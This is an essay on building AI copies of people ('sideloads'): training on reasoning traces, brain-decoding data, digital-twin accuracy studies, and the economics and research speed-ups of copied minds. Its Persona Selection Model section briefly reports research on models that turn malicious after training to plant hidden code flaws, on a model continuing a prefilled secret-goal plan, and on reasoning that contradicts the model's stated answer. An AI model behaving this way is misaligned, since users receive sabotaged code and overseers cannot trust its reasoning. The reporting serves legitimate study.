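These results support the commenter's idea that models can write useful records of thought for other models. But the records are probably poor copies of what the writers thought. GPT-4o-mini produced clean explanations that read more like a good textbook than a mathematician's rough notes. Jin and colleagues found that even the strongest models struggled to infer their users' thoughts from the conversation. A developer who only wants a capable worker can accept this, since a plausible thought that leads to the right conclusion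 may be as useful as the real one.

### Video and brain recordings

A body-worn camera would capture many of the outside influences that Kosoy worried about. One proposal would have 1,000 volunteers record 14 hours a day for five years, producing about 26 million hours of footage for under $2 million. That is less than $400 per volunteer per year, so the budget assumes people would do this almost for free. Researchers have already shown that large-scale recording is possible by recording 15 homes with infants for 12 to 14 hours a day, typically for more than two years. But a video of a mathematician thinking silently contains almost none of the mathematics. Turchin, who builds his sideload from text, considers most video useless for now because it holds so little information for its size.

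Brain recordings might supply the missing part. The best results without surgery come from recording people as they type. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, had 35 volunteers memorise short sentences and type them while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields. Their system got 29 per cent of characters wrong with the scanner and 65 per cent wrong with EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp and is far easier to wear. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes a later version that trained on ten hours of magnetic recordings from each of nine people and got 61 per cent of words right, compared with 8 per cent for earlier non-invasive methods.

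Private thought is harder to decode than typing because it doesn't send clear commands to the fingers. *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora* (Suva, 2026) tested how well software could tell which word a person was silently saying. The software was right 39 per cent of the time with four words to choose from (chance was 25 per cent), and 21 to 26 per cent of the time with eight (chance was 12.5 per cent). Ten kinds of decoder did about equally well, which suggests that the signals and the small datasets were the main limits. Surgical implants get clearer signals, but few people would have one fitted to supply training data. Implants also can't yet read thoughts, according to Weiler's *Could brain implants read our thoughts?*, an interview with a Stanford researcher who works on speech implants.

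The training data would also be hard to label. To train a decoder, a researcher has to know what the person was thinking at each moment, and the person can't report a thought without changing it. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) concludes that a large, labelled dataset of inner monologue "cannot practically be obtained" and proposes silent reading as a substitute, because the researcher knows which words are on the screen.

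Companies are now collecting much more data than academics have. *LibriBrain* (Özdogan, Landau and colleagues, 2025) recorded one person listening to speech for over 50 hours, five times as long as the next comparable set of magnetic recordings. The San Francisco start-up Conduit has recorded about 10,000 hours from thousands of people in six months to train models that turn thoughts into text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*. Bashkansky, a new employee of Conduit, writes in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026) that the similarity between its models' output and what people wrote rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours recorded. Meta found the same pattern in its typing data. On such a line, every tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement, so steady progress soon requires very large amounts of data.

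Even a good decoder might produce poor training data for a sideload. Meta's and Conduit's systems both use a language model to turn a noisy signal into a likely sentence. Where the signal is weak, the sentence comes mostly from the language model, so a sideload trained on it would be learning from the model's guess about the person.

Some proposals would train a model on brain recordings without text. The blog Cosmic Echo's *Possibilities for low-fidelity mind uploading* suggests training a model to predict EEG signals as a language model predicts text. It calculates that this would take 84 million hours of recordings, but its assumptions of 120 billion tokens at three per second give about 11 million hours, which is still over a thousand times Conduit's collection. The larger problem is that signals from the scalp blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so a model could predict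 them well without reproducing the thoughts. Gwern's *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* proposes using EEG only as a constraint. Separate networks would learn to imitate separate brain regions, using every kind of recording from many different people, and together they would have to produce realistic signals for the whole brain. A developer would then adjust the result to fit one person. Gwern does not report any experiments testing this proposal.

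### What developers did instead

Developers found a way to get written reasoning without recording anybody. A reasoning model is a language model that learns to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Its training relies on problems that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check. A basic version of the procedure goes like this:

1. Collect problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.
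2. Have a language model attempt each problem many times, writing out its reasoning before its answer. Some randomness in its choice of tokens makes the attempts differ.
3. Run a program that compares each answer with the known one, or runs the code against the tests.
4. Throw away the attempts that fail.
5. Train a model to predict the remaining attempts token by token, reasoning included.
6. Use the improved model to attempt the problems again, along with harder ones.

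A common alternative to steps 4 and 5 is reinforcement learning, in which the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Ruan and colleagues note that most methods of teaching models to reason depend on answers that a program can check.

The model that writes the attempts needn't be good. If it solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

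1 − 0.95<sup>64</sup> ≈ 96%

If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls to 6 per cent, so the procedure works best on problems the model can only just solve. The commenter had assumed that writing a dataset of thoughts required fairly competent babblers. A checker lets a much worse babbler do it, which is a large part of why the data shortage did not stop progress in mathematics and programming.

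Human-written reasoning has turned out to be less valuable as training data than it looked. According to *Quiet-STaR* (2024), it is expensive, differs from what the model would naturally write, and offers no clear path to solving problems that the human writers can't. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared it with machine-written reasoning. They had a larger model write 64 solutions to each training problem, sorted these by final answer, and trained smaller models either on one of the resulting sets or on human-written solutions. On the MATH benchmark, two of the small models scored 23 per cent after training on machine-written solutions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent after training on human-written ones.

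Training on machine-written solutions with wrong final answers also beat training on the human ones on MATH. Chandra and colleagues explain this partly by style, since a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Rewording the human solutions with a language model helped too. The wrong attempts also contained many correct steps. Correctness still mattered on a harder number game, where models trained on right answers scored 34 to 38 per cent and those trained on wrong ones scored 16 to 21. All the models were small, and the human solutions were finished ones, so the experiment doesn't show that machine-written thoughts are better than a full record of someone thinking.

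Much of the forum thread's plan has therefore come true. Models write text that contains explicit reasoning, developers train new models on it in batches, and the new models write better text. Each copy's parameters stay fixed while it writes, as the commenter assumed.

Reasoning models depart from the plan in how their training text is selected. Training rewards an imitator for matching what a person thought, but it rewards a reasoning model for reaching the right answer by any route. A reasoning model starts with human habits because it first learns from human text, but nothing in the procedure keeps those habits human. A human mathematician's approach survives only if it works at least as well for the model as the alternatives, so the result is a sideload only in a loose sense.

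Checking only the answer also doesn't show whether the reasoning is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained on written solutions to school arithmetic problems. On problems unlike those in training, they could produce plausible but invalid working. They also copied habits unrelated to success. When all the training solutions calculated quantities that the question didn't need, only 40 per cent of the model's solutions to longer problems avoided doing so, compared with 99.9 per cent after ordinary training. This fits Kosoy's point that an imitator can't tell which features of a thought matter.

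A checker also doesn't fully answer the objection about coherence time. A ten-minute problem at five tokens a second takes 3,000 tokens of thought, and one verdict at the end is a reasonable guide to their quality. A month of working hours comes to 2.9 million tokens, and a single verdict on all of them shows very little about which decisions helped, so the learner again needs many long episodes. Developers can run these in parallel and faster than people work, which isn't possible in a think-aloud study. But if judging whether a project succeeded requires a laboratory experiment or an expert's opinion, the experiments and experts will limit how quickly verdicts arrive.

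## How well do today's sideloads copy a person?

Most of today's sideloads of particular people use a general language model, with no extra training, to play a person described in a very long prompt. They are fairly good at recalling facts about the person, but much worse at predicting what that person would decide.

### Turchin's copy of himself

Turchin's prompt begins with general instructions, which he calls the prompt-loader. They tell the language model to act as a superintelligence that can model a person, give about 30 rules for finding and interpreting facts, and set a scene. He found that a scene from an ordinary day works best, because dramatic events push any character into behaviour that has little to do with personality. The ranked core facts and searchable memories come next, along with a file of chat logs that shows his style. He also includes a list of words the sideload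 must not use and some "automatic writing", his thoughts written down without filtering.

He tests the result by talking to it as if he were an old school friend. He corrects its manner by adding samples or a rule such as "be less rude". None of this changes the model's parameters, so he can move the same files to a better model when one comes out.

In *Sideloading*, Turchin estimated that his 2024 sideload of himself, after about a month of work, scored 70 per cent for facts, 20 per cent for manner and nearly zero for original insight. He showed samples to only two friends. The score for facts is probably too high, because he knew which questions to expect and had already written down the answers. He thought the sideload's files held about a tenth of the memories he could have recorded. To test for insight, he asked it for an interesting tweet and usually got something banal. By November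 2025, according to *OpenSideloading*, scores for facts could approach 100 per cent, but jokes were still weak and insight limited.

The language model made Turchin's sideload more vulgar than he is, which he attributed to the model's stereotypes about people of his age and nationality. On hard questions, the sideload often stopped imitating him and answered as an AI assistant, using knowledge he doesn't have.

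### A dead friend as an agent

Igor Kiriluk, who organised transhumanist and effective altruist meetings in Moscow, died in 2022. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes a sideload built from about 4,000 pages (3 million tokens) of his messages, scientific papers and other records. He kept no diary, so the records contain little of his private thinking. He can't correct the copy, so his mother and friends have to judge it.

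The builder told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to play Kiriluk, and let it design most of the surrounding software. The program saves every conversation and then updates a list of current facts. Early versions had no such list, so the sideload could accept that an article had been published and still talk later about finishing it. The program also restarts itself every half hour to consider what to do next. Replies take three to five minutes because many smaller programs, for things like mood and memory, contribute to each one. Kosoy expected that owners could run imitators faster than a human thinks, but this one is far slower than a person in conversation.

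Kiriluk's closest friend wrote that the sideload "conveys the style, slang, and area of interests with high accuracy." Others reacted badly, mostly because of their religious beliefs or their views about consciousness. The builder admits that the sideload often forgets things, keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished doctorate, and needs someone to fix its errors every day.

Approval from a grieving friend or a stranger is weak evidence that a sideload resembles the person. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, which drew on one volunteer's private messages over ten years. People who knew the volunteer ranked possible replies by how likely each was to be genuine. Current methods failed to convince these judges but did far better with strangers. *Who are you?* introduces a stricter test, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine competes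 with the person's friends to impersonate that person.

### A thousand interviews

Larger studies compare simulations with people's actual answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated the tests two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads one person's interview and survey answers, then predicts answers that the researchers held back.

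On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, the simulations matched 72.8 per cent of people's answers. The people themselves gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5 per cent of the time. Researchers often divide the first number by the second, which here gives 92 per cent and suggests a nearly perfect copy. But a program that gives everyone the sample's most common answer matches 59.3 per cent, which comes to 75 per cent on the same scale. It is more informative to ask how much of the gap between that program and people's own consistency the simulations closed:

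(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%

Two thirds is impressive for a two-hour interview and some surveys. The simulations may not need the full two hours, since accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when Park and colleagues used interviews alone and deleted four fifths of each.

The simulations did much worse in the games, in which players decide whether to share money or trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions differed from people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. So using a person's history gave no improvement over predicting the average. The simulations were also biased towards the choice that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value without showing how they act when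 something is at stake.

### Five hundred answers that barely help

A "digital twin" in this research is a language model that is given one person's past answers and predicts new ones. Toubia and colleagues collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of about 2,000 Americans. The twins were 72 per cent accurate on questions they had not been given, which is 88 per cent of the accuracy with which participants repeated their own answers.

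Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. These covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. For each outcome, the accuracy of one prediction was

1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line match, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. The table shows their results beside Park and colleagues' survey results.

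| Source of the prediction | Exact matches (Park and colleagues) | Accuracy (Peng and colleagues) | Correlation (Peng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Sample's most common answer | 59.3% | – | – |
| Language model with no personal information | – | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Language model with demographics | 60.4% | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Language model with a detailed personal record | 72.8% | 74.8% | 0.197 |
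| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | – | – |

In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins given the detailed record were only 0.2 points more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The record did help the twins tell people apart, but the correlation was still weak. Switching to newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't solve the problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a separate analysis of the same twins by Florès, who found accuracy of 76.5 per cent with demographics alone and 75.7 per cent with 500 of the person's answers.

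Park and colleagues' simulations probably did better because the test was closer to the material the model was given. Their interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues used new tasks and mostly an older model, GPT-4.1. A better model may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because Opus 5.5 also did no better with the personal record in the economic games.

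### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A twin can score well with little information about any individual. Suppose ten people rate their trust in their boss from 1 to 7. Three answer 3, four answer 4 and three answer 5.

One set of twins answers 4 every time. The average is exactly right. Six of the ten answers are off by one point, so the average error is 0.6 and the accuracy is

1 − 0.6/6 = 90%

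Yet these twins' answers don't distinguish one person from another. Another set of twins gives three 3s, four 4s and three 5s, assigned to people at random. Now the average and the spread are exactly right. On average, only 34 per cent of individual answers match, and the expected correlation is zero, but the accuracy is still 86 per cent.

Digital twins of real people make a similar mistake to the first set. Peng and colleagues found less variety among the twins than among the people in 94 per cent of outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those the same language model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

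A model may simulate groups well without any personal records. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time in opinion surveys, without interviews or records of individuals. Such a model could be very useful to a pollster, but it isn't a copy of any one voter. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could infer personality from a person's writing, warns that a low average error is not evidence of individual behaviour.

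### Training on ten million choices

Centaur is a clearer case of imitation learning because it learns directly from human decisions. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues gathered 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote them out as text (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice, and set aside a tenth of the participants for testing.

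They measured the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice, and averaged it. Centaur scored 0.44, where lower is better, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models. Turned back into a typical probability, Centaur's score is

e<sup>−0.44</sup> ≈ 64%

The other two come to about 56 and 57 per cent. Centaur also predicted behaviour in experiments unlike those in its training data, including a test of logical reasoning.

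But Centaur is mainly a model of how people behave in experiments. It adapts to an individual using only that person's earlier choices in the same session. When Binz and colleagues had it play a learning game on its own, its runs showed the same mixture of strategies as a human population, from planning ahead to repeating whatever had just earned a reward. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they built their twins on Centaur than when they used GPT-4.1, though they say the cause may have been the older Llama model underlying Centaur or the way they formatted the questions.

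Critics doubt that it models thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and others suspected that such models only spot patterns in a person's past choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this on smaller models of the same kind by hiding what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, but leaving their earlier choices in place. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned, so they had been using the content of the tasks. Oh and Gobet still don't regard the models as theories of cognition, because the models don't explain how anyone makes a choice.

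They also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on familiar experiments, though larger models did clearly better on new ones. GPT-3 is almost 300 times as large, so it should be large enough to imitate simple choices in a laboratory. We can't infer much from these results about how large a model of a working engineer must be.

### Is an AI assistant a sideload of nobody in particular?

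An ordinary AI assistant also learns from a vast record of human behaviour, so it might already count as a sideload that copies no particular person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, gives an account close to this view. To predict text well, a language model has to simulate the people who write it and the characters who appear in it. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, someone chatting with Claude is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

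Models trained to put security flaws into code that users had asked for in good faith then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that hiding a flaw suggests a malicious character, while supplying one on request suggests an obedient one. Researchers have also found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how much a character resembles an assistant. The pattern exists before the assistant training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

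However, the characters a model learns aren't all human. Researchers once started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about runaway AI. Assistants also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as confirming in their private reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 and then telling the user the sum is wrong. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model's limited ability to play the character. That explanation is plausible, but it makes their account harder to refute.

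Assistant training also seems to affect text outside the Assistant's own lines. In one experiment, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before assistant training, the same model usually gave the two results about equal chances across many versions of the test. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's preferences may influence other text the model writes, but they are unsure how complete this account is. They also expect it could hold less well after much more training by reward.

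The strongest evidence against treating assistants as sideloads is that the training that turns language models into assistants makes their behaviour less human. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested models before and after this training on Psych-201, a successor to Centaur's dataset, and found the effect across model families and sizes. It was larger in newer models. The writer Gwern reports a similar impression in *Guardian Angels* (2026), where GPT-3 seemed to imitate Gwern better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro does now, although the newer model is far more capable and has access to much more of Gwern's writing. Gwern has founded a company to build an alternative, so the anecdote deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the Psych-201 results.

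An assistant therefore gets its language and many of its habits from people, but it is a poor predictor of what a person would do. The model as it was before assistant training is closer to a sideload.

### What likeness implies for work

Some of the ways twins fail to copy a person would please an employer. In studies with factual questions, Peng and colleagues' twins tended to know all the answers when the people they represented did not.

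A model can match someone's survey answers without having that person's professional skill. Having it imitate researchers tests skill more closely, though copying a scholar's choice of topic and method is much easier than coming up with the scholar's next good idea. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026), language models came closer to a scholar's work when they had read that scholar's earlier papers instead of somebody else's. But three senior doctoral students, who agreed with one another only moderately, judged at least 89 per cent of the output to be mainly imitation of behaviour.

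Likeness matters more when the copy has to act for a particular person. Gwern proposes a personal model that keeps training on its user's corrections, prompts the user when its predictions are uncertain, and does what the user would want, but better than the user could. It would get its values from the user and most of its skill from the underlying language model. Such a copy needs its own parameters, which makes it more expensive to run, and Gwern suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month.

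For other work, a developer can test what the copied person contributes by giving the same job to the sideload and to its language model without the personal files. If both do equally well, the files add nothing to the sideload's ability. Both will probably do equally well at most jobs, except where the person knows something that the language model doesn't.

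## Would copies of human minds automate work and speed up research?

A copy of a human mind would take over a job if it could do the work and cost less than the person doing it now. Several writers have worked out the consequences, mostly with emulations in mind. The economist Robin Hanson began with an essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and later described a society of emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, wrote about teams of copies in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, considered their effect on the economy in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). Most of their arguments also apply to sideloads that have the original person's skills.

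### What an employer could do with a copy

A brain surgeon takes more than 30 years to raise and train, and can then operate on only one patient at a time. A copy of the surgeon would already be trained. *Replication Ethics* (2017), a thought experiment about creating emulated people, points out that many copies of one emulation need only one brain scan, and that copying software is probably far cheaper than scanning. If a scan cost $4 billion, the lower of the two estimates given earlier, dividing that cost among a thousand copies would bring it to $4 million each, though every copy would still need its own hardware.

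Employers could also be very choosy about whom to copy. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), which discusses whom to upload first, assumes that an accurate emulation would inherit the traits of the original person. A firm with ten vacancies could then fill them all with copies of the best candidate instead of hiring the top ten. Hanson therefore expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand very productive people. The choice of person matters less for a sideload, which may get most of its ability from the underlying language model.

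Copies could also think faster than people. Hanson's typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, but present hardware would allow an emulation to run at five times human speed at most. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash writes 46 times as fast as the human pace assumed earlier, but language models also use many more tokens than people do. If it needs as many as GPT-5 did on software tasks, it would finish an hour of human work in 7 to 73 minutes.

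An employer could save a copy of a mind when it is rested and keen, and start every task from that state. Hanson calls a copy made for one short task a "spur". It might work for a few hours, hand over its results and then end. Starting over each time also erases whatever the copy learned, so this approach suits checking a contract better than running a project that builds on earlier work. Chatbots already work much like this, since most new conversations start with little or no memory of the last one.

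Shulman thought that copies of one person could also form unusually effective teams. They would start with the same memories and aims, so they would have good reason to trust one another, and a firm of copies could spend less on supervision and bargaining. Copies that cared more about their shared aims than their own survival would even let the firm delete them when a task was done. Shulman expected competition to favour such groups, which he called superorganisms. But copies also share blind spots, so one may approve another's mistake.

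### Wages and the cost of hardware

Hanson's central economic claim is that wages would fall almost to the cost of running a copy. Suppose a copied engineer costs $5 an hour to run and human engineers earn $80. Anyone who rents out a copy for $80 an hour makes a profit of $75, so owners keep adding copies until competition pushes the wage down to a little over $5. Human engineers then can't charge more than that for the same work. Hanson expects people who own shares or land to do well, because the economy would grow very fast, but people with only their labour to sell would be in serious trouble. Most copies would also earn barely enough to pay for their hardware.

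Emulations would not set off this process at the prices estimated earlier. An hour of emulated thought would cost $27,000 to $110,000, while an hour of a software engineer's time costs $50 to $100, so the price would have to fall by a factor of 270 to 2,200 to match. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, suggests that hardware could become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective over 10 to 20 years. If it improved tenfold each decade, emulations would match an engineer's wage in 24 to 33 years. Until then, an employer would want an emulation only for work that no available person could do.

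Sideloads already cost less than human workers. An hour of thought from a GPT-3-sized model costs about 31 cents, and GPT-5 could do an hour-long software task for $1 to $10. Hanson's argument therefore fits competent sideloads much better than the emulations he wrote about. It also applies only if the copies are good at the whole job. If a person still has to do one essential part, demand for that part may rise, and so may the wage for doing it.

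Karnofsky focused more on growth than on wages. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, and better ideas produced more food and goods, which supported more people. This feedback loop weakened when richer families stopped having more children. Digital people would restore it, because an owner could use profits to create more workers without waiting twenty years for them to grow up.

The figures in *Explosive growth from AI automation* show how fast such a workforce might grow. They take Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a brain, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a year, and a hardware price at which one dollar buys 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a year. One digital worker then needs

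(3 × 10<sup>22</sup>) / (2 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = $15,000 of hardware

If each worker earned $60,000 a year after running costs and its owner spent a quarter of that, $15,000, on more hardware, the workforce would double every year. This assumes that hardware prices stay constant and that doubling both workers and equipment doubles output. At $15,000 per chip, the 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for one emulation would cost $150 million to $600 million. An emulation earning $60,000 a year would need at least 2,500 years to pay for the hardware to run a second one.

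### How much faster would research go?

Hanson's and Karnofsky's scenarios also depend on copies speeding up research, but thinking is only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which people spend 60 thinking and 40 waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry, such as growing cells or training a model on a fixed number of chips. Researchers who think 100 times as fast finish the thinking in 0.6 weeks but still wait 40 weeks for the experiments. The project then takes 40.6 weeks, so it is only about 2.5 times as fast.

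In general, if waiting takes up a share *w* of the original project and the thinking becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even with infinitely fast thinkers, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*w*.

| Share of project spent waiting | Thinking 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
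| 40% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The 40 per cent is only an example, since a mathematician may wait for almost nothing and somebody testing whether a drug prevents dementia waits for years. When waiting takes 40 per cent of the time, the first increases in thinking speed bring most of the gain. An emulated team running at five times human speed would make the project 1.9 times as fast, and a language model at the faster end of its range, about eight times human speed, would make it 2.1 times as fast. To an em thinking at 100 times human speed, a four-week experiment would seem to last nearly eight years, although its owner could pause it.

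More copies help in a similar way, but less efficiently, because they duplicate one another's work and have to keep each other informed. Economists often represent this by assuming that *N* researchers get as much done as *N*<sup>λ</sup> researchers would without these problems, with λ below 1. If λ is one half, 100 copies do the thinking 10 times as fast as one, and the 100-week project takes 46 weeks. Adding another 9,900 copies would save less than six more weeks, bringing the total to 40.6.

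Copies could instead try different approaches to the same problem. If the quality of their attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Each tenfold increase in copies adds less than the one before. The gain is smaller for copies of the same person, because their attempts are less independent. If half the variance in quality comes from things all the copies share, such as a mistaken belief about the problem, the gain is multiplied by √½, and the best of 100 is on average only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Somebody also has to recognise which attempt is best.

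A large team could run more experiments at once if it had the laboratories or chips, but this saves time only when the experiments don't depend on each other's results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) also point out in *TasteVal* that extra chips let a researcher try more things at once, but only extra time lets one experiment's results guide the next.

### Could better experiments raise the limit?

The main objection to the 2.5-fold limit is that it assumes a fixed list of experiments. A researcher with more time to think might pick out the two experiments in ten that settle a question and skip the rest. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how people learn by experiment, separates research output into the number of experiments, how much a researcher learns from each and how well they choose them. The Amdahl's law calculation above leaves out the last two.

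Researchers call the skill of choosing experiments well "research taste". *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes it as a multiplier on computing power, because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware. The post also cites AI 2027's claim that, without better choices of experiments, hardware shortages and the time each experiment takes would soon cause sharply diminishing returns.

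*TasteVal* measures part of this skill. A model proposes experiments on a problem in AI research and interprets the results, while a separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in all. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same job under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the standard. When a model matches the expert's final score, its compute multiplier is

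expert's chip hours / model's chip hours

A model that gets there in 20 hours when the expert took 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37. If its judgment carried over to the 100-week project, the 40 weeks of waiting would shrink to about 17. If thinking were also 100 times faster, the project would take 18 weeks and run 5.6 times as fast, with a range from 2.8 to 10 times. The objection is a good one, but the extra gain comes from judgment, which a fast copy of a mediocre researcher might lack.

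It is less clear whether extra thinking improves that judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens (11 hours of thought at the assumed human pace) or the experiment ended. This made the model an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with chip time and cost 53 per cent more, but the range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement.

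Models are improving much faster on chip time than on final results. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for a run with an expert.

Each task comes with a quick and reliable score, which suits the models in an important way. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never had to work without scores, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare under equal conditions. But most researchers do have to build their own measure of progress. The strongest experts also first checked how much results varied by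 chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the result is not clear evidence of a limit specific to AI. Forty chip hours may be too little computing to invent something new, or the tasks may not require it.

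*TasteVal* supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one worth solving. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies, but mostly failed to choose better questions. A copy of the political scientist would presumably be as good at choosing questions as the original, which is one advantage copying a person would still have.

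### What AI agents do in research now

AI companies already use AI agents in research on a large scale. These agents are built from language models and aren't copies of anyone, but they share most of a copy's advantages. They are trained once and copied freely, they run in parallel, and they start each task fresh. Their record is therefore a partial test of the forecasts about copied workers.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents were completing, without help, a larger share of the research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the rise may reflect better delegation, because the researchers chose what to delegate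 and their choices changed over the period.

A 46 per cent success rate doesn't save 46 per cent of the work, because somebody has to check the result. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, the expected time is

*c* + 3(1 − *p*) hours

If checking takes 20 minutes, a three-hour task takes just under two hours at October's success rate and about 2 hours 40 minutes at March's. If checking takes an hour, October's rate still saves 23 minutes, but March's adds 19. A fairly modest rise in reliability can therefore turn an agent that wastes time into one that saves it.

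The agents' skills are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of jobs writing complex code for inference (running finished models). If every research project needed both skills, the weaker one would hold it back, much as slow experiments do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI expects that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate will continue to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. At that time, high-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people set the priorities.

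The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at the prices the company charges customers, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. That works out to roughly $50 an hour, though this mixes a median with an average, and OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. A software engineer costs about the same, while a small model working at human pace costs only cents per hour. If Hanson's reasoning holds, the price of this work will fall towards the cost of the chips. So far, OpenAI seems to be using agents mainly to get more from its researchers. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

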